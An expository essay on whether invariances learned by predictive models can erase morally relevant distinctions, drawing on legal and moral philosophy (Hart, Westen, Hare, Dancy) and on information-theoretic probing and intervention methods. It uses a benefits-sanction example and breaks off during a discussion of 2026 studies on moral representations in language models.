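# Whether Invariances Learned by Predictive Models Can Erase Morally Relevant Distinctions

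## Representations, predictors and invariance

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to past examples so that it can predict something about new cases, such as whose face a photograph shows, which word a speaker said, or whether a person will repay a loan. Training also gives the model invariances, which are differences between inputs that don't change what the model computes. Most are useful, since a face recognition program, for example, should return the same name in sunlight and in lamplight. But a difference that doesn't help prediction may still be a reason to treat two people differently, and if the model is invariant to it, a decision based only on the model can't take it into account. Much injustice consists of the opposite failing, which is giving weight to a difference that should have none, such as race in hiring. Studying learned invariances therefore means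 asking both whether they can erase morally relevant distinctions and which ones justice requires.

### Encoder, representation and readout

We can divide a model into two stages, an encoder f and a readout h. The encoder turns the input x into a representation, a list of numbers that the readout uses in place of the input. The readout turns the representation into a prediction, a score or a decision, so the model computes h(f(x)). Capital letters stand for the quantities in general, so X is the input, Z = f(X) is the representation and Y is the outcome to predict.

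Engineers used to design most representations by hand. A lender's analyst, for example, might reduce a loan application to income, debts and years in the current job. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods that learn representations from data, observes that much of the effort of applying machine learning went into such preparation. It also says that a good representation is, among other things, useful as input to a predictor. In a deep neural network, training adjusts the encoder and the readout together until the prediction errors are small, and nobody specifies what each number in the representation stands for.

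One encoder can also serve many readouts. A hospital might train an encoder on an archive of scans and later attach one readout for fractures and another for tumors. Each readout can use only the information the encoder kept, and the encoder's designers may not have had that use in mind.

### Invariance as sorting

An encoder f sorts each input into exactly one class, and two inputs x and x' share a class when they receive the same code, f(x) = f(x'). *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) bases its theory of invariance on sortings of this kind. In this theory, a prediction task is invariant when all inputs in the same class have the same outcome probabilities. The ideal code for all such tasks is a function M that only indexes the classes, so M(x) = M(x') exactly when x and x' are in the same class.

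Dubois and colleagues' simplest example is a run of coin flips. Storing 100 fair flips in order takes 100 bits. If the order is irrelevant to every question anyone will ask, it is enough to store the number of heads, which fits into seven bits. This saves space by discarding the order, so a count of 50 heads can't be used to recover whether the first flip came up heads. They applied the same principle to photographs and built a compressor that needed less than a thousandth of the storage of JPEG on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, without reducing a classifier's accuracy.

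Everything else rests on the fact that if f(x) = f(x'), then h(f(x)) = h(f(x')) for every readout h. This holds because h receives the same code both times, and a function returns one output for each input. More computing power, more training for the readout or better intentions from its designer cannot change this. A randomized readout may give x and x' different results on a particular run, but the probability of each result is the same for both.

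The fact applies only to decisions based on the code alone. An official who has the original file as well as the score can still tell x from x'.

A model can give two inputs the same output even when its encoder gives them different codes. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows this with a short construction. It appends further information q(x) to the code of any encoder f, so that the new representation is the pair (f(x), q(x)), and the readout uses only f(x). Every prediction stays the same, but the new representation may separate inputs that f merged, so the encoder cannot be identified from predictions alone. Sevetlidis also trained models on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with land or water in the background, and found that models with similar accuracy could differ in what their representations held, depending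 on the training constraints. A claim of invariance therefore has to specify whether the encoder gives two inputs the same code or the model only gives them the same output.

### Why learning needs invariance

Raw data vary mostly in ways that do not matter for the task. Favelle, Hill and Claes (2017), in *About Face*, cite measurements in which changing the lighting altered the image of a face more than changing the viewpoint, and either change altered it more than changing the person. A program that compared photographs point by point would therefore often find two people in the same lighting more alike than one person in different lighting. Human vision compensates only partly for such changes. In an experiment by Favelle and colleagues, students who had just seen an unfamiliar face from the front picked it out of a pair 89% of the time when the pair also faced forward, and about 80% when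 both heads were turned 45 degrees to the side. People do much better with familiar faces across changes of view and light, most likely because they have seen those faces in many conditions.

Speech presents the same difficulty. One speaker's vowel in "heed" can match another speaker's vowel in "hid" on the two main frequencies that distinguish vowels, yet listeners still identify the intended vowel almost without error. Luthra (2023), in *Why are listeners hindered by talker variability?*, argues that listeners can do this without discarding information about the speaker. Voices differ in regular ways, and listeners can use what they have learned about a voice to interpret its vowels. They can therefore identify the same word across speakers, which is an invariant output, without having an invariant representation.

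Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated how much data invariance saves in kernel regression, a standard method for fitting smooth functions to data. If the right answer stays the same under a finite set of transformations, and the engineer builds this into the model, the effective number of examples is multiplied by the number of transformations. For example, if a picture keeps its label in all four quarter-turns, 1,000 pictures are as useful as 4,000 would be without the built-in invariance. The gain can be larger still for a continuous family, such as rotation through any angle, because the problem loses a dimension and the error shrinks faster as data accumulate. Neural networks resemble kernel methods only in certain regimes, so the exact figures do not carry over to every model, but the direction of the effect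 is not in dispute. A learner that treated every difference as significant would hardly ever meet the same case twice, and would have little to generalize from.

The theorem assumes that the right answer is the same across the transformed cases. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) examined what happens when this assumption fails. It documented networks that fail to react to meaningful changes in their inputs. Earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err, had concentrated on networks that react to meaningless changes. The experiments used a network whose computations can run backward, which made it possible to alter the content of an image while keeping every number that reached the final classifier fixed. By the elementary fact above, no replacement for that classifier could have detected the change.

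### Where invariance comes from

In models that make or inform decisions about people, invariance has five main sources.

- A column left out of the input: if a file records how many appointments a person missed but not why, two people who differ only in their reasons are the same input, and every encoder gives them the same code.
- The choice of label: a model that learns to predict whether a person will miss an appointment gains nothing from separating the reasons for past absences, except where those reasons help with the forecast.
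- The training objective: a model that must reconstruct its whole input has to encode incidental detail, as *VJEPA* (2026) proves for a simple case, while a model that predicts only a representation of what comes next can leave such detail out.
- Altered copies of the data: engineers crop, rotate or recolor a picture and train the model to treat the copy and the original alike.
- A penalty for encoding an attribute: engineers train a second model to guess, say, a person's sex from the representation, and penalize the encoder whenever the guess succeeds.

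Only the missing column guarantees any invariance by itself, and that guarantee is weaker than it may appear because other columns can carry traces of the missing one. The other four factors push an encoder toward invariance, but how far depends on the data and the course of training.

### An example: the benefits office

A benefits office wants to predict which claimants will miss their next appointment. The office and its figures are invented. Its archive records whether the claimant attended each past appointment. The model learns to predict this value, called the label, which is 1 for a missed appointment and 0 for a kept one.

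A base rate is the share of a group for which the predicted outcome is true. If claimants miss 20% of their appointments, the base rate is 20%. Base rates can differ between groups. Disabled claimants might miss 30% and all others 18%, which gives 20% overall if disabled claimants account for one appointment in six. Such a gap may have more than one cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, and compares that gap to the one between more and less policed communities in arrest records, whose labels partly reflect where the police were.

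Disability is a protected attribute, which means that law or ethics restricts treating people differently because of it. According to a Carnegie Mellon University statistics lecture, US law generally prohibits discrimination in employment, housing, lending and education on grounds that include race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin and age.

The word "proxy" has two uses. It can mean a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. If the office deletes the disability column but keeps the number of hospital letters on file, that number is a proxy for disability, much as a postcode can be a proxy for race. "Proxy" can also mean a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, an office may use missed appointments as a proxy for willingness to look for work, which no column records.

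A score is calibrated when it matches the observed rate of the outcome, so that about 30% of claimants who score 30% miss the appointment. Calibration within groups means this holds for each group separately. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures departures from this as the difference between two groups' average outcomes at the same score. When the difference is zero at every score, a claimant's group adds no information about the outcome beyond the score.

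A score can be calibrated without distinguishing between individuals in a group. An office that gave every disabled claimant a score of 30% and everyone else 18% would be calibrated within both groups. Calibrated scores can also produce different error rates across groups. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* starts from a calibrated score and finds a higher false-alarm rate in the group with the higher base rate. Raising the other group's false-alarm rate to the same level, 26.9%, requires lowering that group's cut-off to 0.30.

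Suppose two claimants have each missed three appointments, one because of hospital stays and the other for no reason. Both have a 40% chance of missing the next one, the first because the illness may return and the second because the habit may continue. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) states that an encoder can merge two inputs without making predictions worse only if the outcome probabilities are the same for both, p(y|x) = p(y|x'). The two claimants meet this condition. If their probabilities were 30% and 50%, a shared code would force the same forecast on both, 40% if the two kinds of claimant were equally common, and the predictions would be worse. At 40% each, merging them loses no accuracy and the score is also calibrated, so neither a test of accuracy nor a test of calibration would reveal that the encoder had merged them.

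Merging the two claimants is harmless for sending reminders, since both need one equally. It becomes a problem if the office uses the same code to decide on sanctions, which are cuts in payment for failing to meet a requirement. Only the claimant without a reason might fairly be sanctioned, but a rule that relies on the shared code alone must sanction both, sanction neither, or give both the same chance of being sanctioned.

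British law makes the distinction that the code has lost. Under *Part 1 Universal credit* of the Welfare Reform Act 2012, a claimant can be sanctioned for failing to comply with a work-related requirement only if the failure was "for no good reason". The government's guidance, *Universal Credit sanctions*, gives a clashing hospital appointment and unexpected illness as examples of what claimants should report. A single claimant aged 25 or over who loses the full standard allowance loses £13.90 a day. According to *Sanctionable Failures* (2025), a study by the British legal charity Public Law Project, 90.8% of sanctions between February 2024 and April 2025 were for missing an interview with a work coach or arriving late.

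The British procedure collects the reason for an absence separately, by sending the claimant a request that should arrive after the absence and allows seven days to answer. A model that has only attendance counts never receives that answer. Even with the reason in its input, a model that only forecasts the next absence could drop it without losing accuracy. An office that wanted one encoder for both reminders and sanctions would have to make the encoder keep the reason, even though the forecast does not need it.

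## Moral relevance and predictive relevance

A difference between two cases is morally relevant to a decision if it gives a reason to treat them differently in that decision. It is predictively relevant if it helps a model predict its training target. In the benefits office, the reason for an absence was morally relevant to the sanction but did not improve the forecast. A difference can also be relevant to one decision or target but not another. A person's age matters to whether they may vote but not to whether they deserve a fair trial, and it may help to forecast car accidents but not lottery wins.

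### Like cases alike

Discussions of moral relevance usually start from the precept "treat like cases alike". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism traces the precept to Plato and Aristotle and describes it as still the dominant view of equality when Rousseau wrote on the subject in 1754. To illustrate it, Aristotle argued that among equally good flute players, those of better birth have no claim to better flutes, because birth contributes nothing to the playing.

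To the precept "treat like cases alike", the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added "and treat different cases differently" in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He noted that any group of people resemble each other in some respects and differ in others, and that the precept is "an empty form" until someone settles which respects count. A law against homicide would be unjust if it treated red-haired murderers differently from the rest, and equally unjust if it refused to treat the sane and the insane differently. The precept alone does not explain why sanity counts and hair color does not.

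It is sometimes easy to tell which features are relevant. Hart observed that an official who applies an existing law can take the relevant features from the law itself. A law's purpose may also determine what is relevant. For example, claimants' needs are relevant under a law meant to relieve poverty. The capacities a role requires may do the same, which is why laws deny children the vote. In other cases, people with different moral outlooks may never agree on what is relevant.

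In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the American law professor Peter Westen concluded that lawyers and philosophers should give up the language of equality. His argument works by elimination, as Steven Burton explained in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982). The precept that people who are alike should be treated alike would apply to nobody if "alike" meant alike in every respect, and it would require the same treatment for everyone if "alike" meant alike in at least one respect. "Alike" must therefore mean alike according to a moral standard that prescribes a treatment. But anyone who has that standard can apply it to each person directly, so comparing people adds nothing.

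Applied to models, Westen's objection is that nobody can use the precept "treat like cases alike" to criticize a model without a standard that comes from outside the model. Let r(x) be the treatment that the correct standard prescribes for case x, and let a(x) = h(f(x)) be the decision that a model's encoder f and readout h produce. Two cases are morally alike when r(x) = r(x'). "Treat like cases alike" then requires a(x) = a(x') whenever r(x) = r(x'), and "treat different cases differently" requires a(x) ≠ a(x') whenever r(x) ≠ r(x'). Every model passes both tests if its own decisions serve as the standard.

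Treating like cases alike restricts only the model's output. The encoder may give two like cases different codes, as long as the readout maps both codes to the same output. Treating different cases differently also restricts the encoder, since no readout can separate cases that share a code. A model can therefore meet both requirements with a detailed representation and a readout that ignores much of the detail.

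Burton replied to Westen that rules are just as empty as equality. He imagined one state that makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy and another that makes it a crime to hang any person, including the governor. Both acts express a political opinion and harm the governor's interests. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but its text does not determine which of these aspects counts. A court has to compare each act with others whose status it already knows, such as a public speech against the governor. Burton quoted the legal scholar Edward Levi, who wrote that the problem for the law is when it is just "to treat different cases as though they were the same".

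If Burton is right, an engineer can't look up r in advance, because people partly work out the standard by comparing cases, and they need the details of the cases to do that. A training objective supplies a ready-made standard, under which two inputs are alike when their outcome probabilities are the same. That standard takes effect whether or not anyone has considered it morally.

### Hare, Dancy and fixed invariances

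An encoder's invariances are usually fixed before the encoder is applied to a particular case. Whether this is morally acceptable depends on how consistently the same features matter morally from case to case. The twentieth-century British philosophers Richard Hare and Jonathan Dancy disagreed sharply about this.

Hare held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges one case is committed to the same judgment about any case with the same general features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, universalizability implies that a mere difference of identity is not relevant. In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors. If B judges that he ought to imprison A, he accepts a principle under which C ought to imprison B. He can't exempt himself on the grounds that he is B, because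 being B is not a general feature.

This gives a model one fixed invariance, which is that its decision should stay the same if two people exchange places and all the general features of the situation stay the same. Moral principles can still be specific. Hare distinguished "universal" principles, which name no individual, from "general" ones, which cover a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "always tell the truth" but much more specific. A principle may therefore depend on fine details, and an encoder that discards them may make the principle impossible to apply.

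Dancy denied that moral thinking needs principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the core of the position is that a feature may count in favor of an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. An act's illegality is normally a reason against it, but it can be a reason for it when someone wants to protest an unjust law. Reasons for belief can vary in the same way. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to think the object is blue.

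Suppose an engineer wants an encoder to ignore a feature u, which may take the value u or u'. Let v be everything else about the case. The invariance is morally safe only if r(u, v) = r(u', v) for every v that the model will meet. Showing that u makes no difference in typical cases is not enough, because on Dancy's view there may always be an unusual v that makes u a reason. The encoder must also preserve the features of v that have this effect. Peter Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, gives the example of a bluffing game, where the fact that a statement is a lie becomes a reason for making it instead of a reason against. Dancy calls the setting an "enabler" and does not count it as part of the reason. An encoder that preserved the lie but not the game would therefore preserve the reason and still lead to the wrong judgment.

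The two views are closer in practice than they look, because Hare could write the exception into the principle, as "do not lie except in bluffing games". Hare and Dancy disagree about whether anyone can finish the list of exceptions. If it can be finished for a given decision, an engineer may discard everything not on it. If it can't, it is safer to keep detail in the representation and discard it only in the readout, which is easier to change for a new context. Dancy's view allows that some reasons may happen to work the same way everywhere, so it doesn't rule out every fixed invariance.

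### The two kinds of relevance crossed

Suppose a court sentences people convicted of assault, and a model predicts whether each person will be arrested again within two years. The table gives one example of each kind of difference. Its entries about prediction are assumed for illustration.

| | Morally relevant to the sentence | Morally irrelevant to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts re-arrest** | The offender hurt the victim for pleasure | One of the offender's parents went to prison |
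| **Does not predict re-arrest** | The offender acted under threat from someone else | The offender has red hair |

An offender's cruelty matters both for prediction and for deciding a just punishment, while hair color matters for neither. Other differences matter for only one of the two. A model gains accuracy by distinguishing offenders according to their parents' history, which a judge should disregard. It gains none by distinguishing those who acted under threat from those who acted freely, although a judge should punish them differently. Training leads a model to distinguish cases according to how much doing so improves prediction, so the same process can make the model too sensitive to a morally irrelevant difference and not sensitive enough to a relevant one.

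Where each entry belongs depends on the decision and the prediction target. For example, a charity that counsels prisoners' children has good reason to consider whether a parent went to prison, and red hair would help a model predict sunburn.

### The main argument

The argument that learned invariances can erase morally relevant distinctions has three premises.

1. Training keeps the differences that lower its loss, the number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and does not reliably keep the rest.
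2. Some morally relevant differences do not lower the loss.
3. A decision built on the representation cannot use what the representation lacks.

The conclusion is that a decision built on such a representation can treat morally different cases alike.

Training can remove a difference that is useless for prediction, but a model may keep such a difference by accident or because it is tied to a useful one. How often training removes these differences is a question for experiments. The claim about decisions follows from the definition of a function, though a distinction can be partly lost. The second premise is the only one that depends on a view about morality, and it is the one a philosopher is most likely to dispute.

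### Does morality depend only on outcomes?

Consequentialists hold that the moral evaluation of an act depends ultimately on the value of its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) recounts an example by the English philosopher William Godwin, who in 1793 imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin chose the archbishop, whose writings would benefit thousands of readers. On this view, the difference between the two people matters because it affects what happens next, which is the kind of thing a model can learn to predict.

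This objection is correct about one possible model. Suppose the right act is always the one with the best expected consequences, and a model predicts the total value that would follow from each available act in each case. An encoder that loses no accuracy on that task merges two cases only if every act has the same expected value in both. The best act is then the same in both, so merging them erases no morally relevant difference, and Premise 2 is false of this model.

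Many people, however, believe that some reasons to act depend on the past. The British philosopher W. D. Ross used promises as his main example, which the reference entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* retells with names. Ted has promised to help Ed with the harvest, which would produce 1,000 units of good. He then finds that he could produce 1,001 units by helping Belinda, whom he has promised nothing. A theory that requires people always to produce the most good would require Ted to break his promise for one extra unit, and Ross thought that this conflict with common sense counted heavily against the theory. If helping either person would produce exactly 1,000 units, even a perfect forecast of the good produced would give Ted no way to choose between them, but his promise would still give him a reason to help Ed.

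A utilitarian may answer that broken promises damage trust, and that the calculation should include this damage. But we can include it and adjust the figures until the totals are equal again. The utilitarian then has to say that the promise itself has no moral weight, which is consistent but hard to accept.

Differences in desert and consent can also be irrelevant to prediction. An innocent and a guilty defendant may be equally likely to break the law next year, but only the guilty one deserves punishment for last year's crime. Two patients may have the same chance of recovering after an operation, though one has agreed to it and the other has refused. A model can therefore forecast crime or recovery without distinguishing between the people in either pair.

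Some consequentialists would agree that these differences matter to the decision. Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules whose general adoption would do the most good, and those rules would presumably tell people to keep promises and to punish only the guilty. Anyone applying such rules still has to know who promised what. So premise 2 conflicts only with act consequentialism, which judges each act directly by its outcomes.

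Even an act consequentialist should accept premise 2 for most existing models, because they predict one recorded event, such as an arrest or a missed payment, under whatever practice produced the records, rather than the total value of every available act. Consider 200 patients who each have a 20% chance of dying within a year if untreated. A drug would halve the risk for 100 of them and do nothing for the others, and the hospital has 100 doses. The two groups differ in their risk of death with treatment, but a model trained to predict death without treatment can be just as accurate without distinguishing them. If the hospital therefore hands out the doses at random, it prevents about five deaths, compared with about ten if it could identify the patients who would respond.

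Another objection to premise 2 is that exact ties in risk are rare. People who committed a crime under threat are probably at least slightly more or less likely to be arrested again than people who acted freely, and even a slight difference lets a model lower its loss by separating them. But the gain can be tiny. For example, two equally common kinds of offender might have re-arrest rates of 40% and 41%. A model that forecasts 40.5% for both has an average squared error of 0.240975, against 0.240950 for a model that forecasts each rate correctly. Separating them removes about one ten-thousandth of the error. The moral importance of the threat does not depend on that figure and could be very large. Premise 2 is therefore better read as the weaker claim that some morally relevant differences lower the loss little or not at all, which is hard to deny.

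### Impartiality as an invariance

Justice often requires merging cases. The philosopher Bernard Gert, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts as its starting point, held that a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if who in the group benefits or suffers does not influence what the person does in that respect. Impartiality in this sense is an invariance. For example, a professor on a hiring committee is impartial between candidates if swapping two equally qualified ones would not change the choice. Gert's definition concerns actions, so it requires the output to be invariant but not the representation. A judge who knows that a defendant's father went to prison can still be impartial if that knowledge doesn't affect the sentence.

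Making a model ignore predictive but morally irrelevant features reduces its accuracy, and a court should often accept that loss. Suppose 45% of offenders with an imprisoned parent are arrested again, and 35% of the others. A judge who added a year to every sentence in the first group might prevent some crimes. But the extra year would punish offenders for what a parent did, and more than half of those who served it would not have been arrested again anyway. Hart's examples of plainly unjust laws include punishing assaults on non-white victims less severely and exempting members of the established church from the death penalty. Evidence that church membership predicts good behavior would not justify that exemption. Ordinary predictive training, however, keeps any such distinction that improves accuracy, so an engineer who wants the invariance has to add it deliberately.

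Philosophers disagree about how far impartiality extends. Godwin would have rescued the archbishop even if the chambermaid had been his mother, and asked "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'" that could overturn the verdict. Most people think parents owe their children special care and that strict impartiality belongs mainly to roles such as judge and umpire. John Taurek argued in 1977 that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others should toss a coin, so that everyone has an equal chance. The coin toss makes the decision invariant to the number of people on each side, which most consequentialists think should decide it.

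An invariance can also be impartial in Gert's sense and plainly wrong. A parent who has repeatedly promised an heirloom to one son and then tosses a coin between both sons favors neither, but ignores the promise. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would give them equal treatment without treating them as equals, a distinction the encyclopedia takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The moral philosopher Brad Hooker addresses this problem in his account of applying rules impartially, which counts partiality as a fault when it conflicts with being guided by the distinctions that the rule makes pivotal. An impartial judge must therefore reliably notice guilt as well as disregard family history.

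The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* (2018) that institutions sometimes do well to ignore even relevant differences. A court that follows precedent decides a new case like an old one, sometimes despite differences that matter, because the practice provides stability and predictability and restrains judges with different opinions. Pass/fail grading gives an excellent student and a barely adequate one the same result. If Schauer is right, showing that a model treats morally different cases alike is not enough to condemn it, since there may be a good institutional reason for doing so. But a school can defend pass/fail grading because it knows which differences the grade conceals. The users of a learned representation can't defend it in this way until they find out which cases it treats alike.

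## Erased, hard to read, or present but unused

A model's output may fail to reflect a distinction for any of three reasons. The representation may hold no trace of the distinction, hold it in a form that the available readouts can't extract, or hold it in a readable form while the readout gives it no weight. The distinction is erased only in the first case, though people often call all three "erasure". The reason determines which tests can detect the problem and whether anyone can repair it.

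The benefits office example can illustrate each condition. Let D be 1 if a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment and 0 otherwise, and suppose half of all claimants had a good reason.

### Erased: zero mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy measures that uncertainty. The entropy of a distinction D is H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d), which is 1 bit when D is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 0 when D is certain. The mutual information between D and a representation Z is I(D;Z) = H(D) − H(D|Z), where H(D|Z) is the average uncertainty about D that remains after seeing Z. The distinction is erased when I(D;Z) = 0, which happens exactly when D and Z are statistically independent.

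Suppose the code contains only the number of missed appointments. Half the claimants missed one and the rest missed three, and half of each group had a good reason. Seeing the code leaves an official as uncertain as before about whether a claimant had a good reason, so I(D;Z) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Now suppose that 80% of claimants who missed one appointment had a good reason, against 20% of those who missed three. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits, so the code has lost only part of the distinction. But two claimants with the same count still have the same code and no readout can tell them apart, so positive mutual information across the population doesn't guarantee that a given pair can be distinguished.

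Exact erasure may be rare inside large networks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that converts each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers. They assumed that two different sentences practically never produce identical lists, and proved that under this assumption BERT's representation contains exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The proof ignores numerical rounding. Exact erasure is more likely when the representation is coarse, as when an office keeps only a risk score rounded to a whole percentage, or when the input never contained the distinction.

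### Hard to read: usable information

Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computing power would be enough to decrypt them, but someone with an ordinary computer and no key learns practically nothing from them.

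Xu and colleagues therefore fix in advance a class V of permitted readouts, such as all networks of a certain size. Each readout assigns a probability to every possible value of D, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true value. Let H_V(D|Z) be the lowest average loss that readouts in V can reach when they receive Z, and H_V(D) the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

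I_V(Z → D) = H_V(D) − H_V(D|Z)

If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. A distinction is hard to read for the class V if the mutual information is positive but the usable information is zero or close to it.

Suppose the encoder gives each claimant two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Each is 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the claimant had a good reason exactly when the two numbers differ. Anyone who compares the numbers knows the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now let V contain only logistic regressions, which multiply each number by a fixed weight, add the results and convert the sum into a probability. Half of the claimants had a good reason whether z₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of z₂. No choice of weights gives a lower average loss than forecasting 50% for everyone, so the usable information is 0 bits.

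If an engineer adds the product z₁z₂ to the code, a logistic regression can compute z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, which is 1 when the numbers differ and 0 when they match. The usable information rises to 1 bit, although z₁ and z₂ already determine the product. Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does, even though it can never increase mutual information.

"Hard to read" therefore always means hard for some class of readouts. Xu and colleagues found that, on three datasets common in fairness research, representations trained to hide a protected attribute from one kind of network leaked it to other kinds.

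### Present but unused

A distinction is present but unused when a probe can read it from the representation but changing it there has no effect on the output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a frozen representation. Suppose the code holds the number of missed appointments m and the reason r, where r = D, and the readout forecasts the chance of another absence as 0.10 + 0.10m + 0r. A probe could read r with perfect accuracy, but for a claimant who has missed three appointments, changing r from 0 to 1 while holding m fixed would leave the forecast at 40%. Sevetlidis's construction produces this condition by appending information that the readout ignores.

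Comparing average outputs isn't enough to show whether the readout uses the reason. If claimants with a good reason had missed four appointments on average and the others two, the average forecasts would be 50% for the first group and 30% for the second, even though the readout gives the reason no weight.

### What a probe can show

Pimentel and colleagues showed that a probe sets a lower bound on mutual information. If the probe's average loss is L bits, then I(D;Z) ≥ H(D) − L. For a distinction with 1 bit of entropy, a loss of 0.4 bits on new cases is evidence that the representation holds at least 0.6 bits about the distinction. A loss of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of every representation. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove erasure, since a better probe might succeed. For example, a logistic-regression probe would gain nothing from z₁ and z₂, even though together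 they completely determine the distinction.

A probe's success can also mislead, because a powerful probe may learn much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by comparing how well probes did on a real task and a random one. The real task was to label words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on, using the representations of a language model called ELMo. In the random task, each word had the same arbitrary label in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label.

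A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The extra layer barely improved part-of-speech tagging but made the probe much better at memorizing. The larger probe's high tagging score is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible form, since a probe that can recognize words can learn their parts of speech during its own training.

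Pimentel and colleagues objected that, in terms of information, learning the task from a representation is the same as finding the answer in it. They argued that researchers should always choose the most accurate probe, because it gives the tightest bound on how much information the representation contains about the answer. That is good advice for someone who suspects erasure, since only the failure of strong probes can make erasure plausible. But an office that wants to know whether its own simple scoring formula could use a distinction should test an equally simple probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise by measuring how briefly one can describe the labels given the representation, with a penalty for the probe's complexity.

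Random labels need careful design too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can never help a probe predict random labels, after a probe that looked selective by other evidence scored 74% on a random task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts.

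### What an intervention can show

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe reads. To test this, researchers intervene on activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input. In activation patching, they save an activation from one run, copy it into a run on a different input and check whether the output moves toward the first run's output. They may also replace an activation with its average, which removes the information it carried about the particular input, or add a chosen direction to it, which is called steering.

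Patching usually copies more than the distinction of interest. If an engineer copies the whole code of a claimant with five absences and a good reason into the model's run on a claimant with three absences and none, the forecast rises from 40% to 60%, but the reason contributed nothing to the change. To isolate the reason's effect, the engineer has to change r alone, which is easy in a two-number code but hard in a network that spreads each property over thousands of numbers.

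Strong steering can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so a change in the output shows that the direction can affect the model's behavior, but not that it normally does. If steering has no effect, that result applies only to the layer, output and inputs that the researchers tested. The same information may still reach the output by another route or affect the answer to a different question.

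### Networks often keep more than their task needs

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, although human experts know of no obvious sign of race in such images. On X-rays, the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from the distribution of diseases gave 0.61, so neither could explain the result.

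Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to predict race, so their result shows that the images contain information about race. It does not show whether a network trained only to detect disease would keep that information, or whether it would use what it kept. Glocker and colleagues (2023) studied whether chest X-ray models use this information and concluded that being able to predict race from a disease model's representation is not enough to show that the model relies on it.

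Song and Shmatikov, in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2020), tested more directly whether networks keep information their task doesn't require. They found that a network trained only to classify faces as male or female had also learned to distinguish people's races, including races absent from its training data, and individual identities. They called this overlearning and found it in several image and text models. It probably happens because features useful for one task, such as the shapes of facial parts, are also useful for many others.

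Overlearning makes it less safe to infer that a representation has lost a difference that did not help prediction. The main argument of the previous section assumed only that training doesn't reliably keep such differences, which is still true. But when a model treats morally different cases alike, an investigator shouldn't assume the difference has been erased before testing for it with strong probes.

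### The dispute over moral content in language models

Studies published in 2026 appear to contradict each other about whether language models represent moral distinctions. In March, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) reported that 23 models failed to represent the difference between opposed moral categories or how typical a case is of its category. Neither larger size nor explicit training for good behavior removed the problem. The researchers compared the models with about 251,000 moral vectors, which they built from a dataset of everyday social judgments using prototype theory, which holds that people organize concepts around typical cases.

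Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found structured separation between moral concerns in 14 models. They used moral foundations theory, which divides these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction inside the model for each foundation, they averaged the model's activations over short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. They then measured how far Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation fell along each direction.

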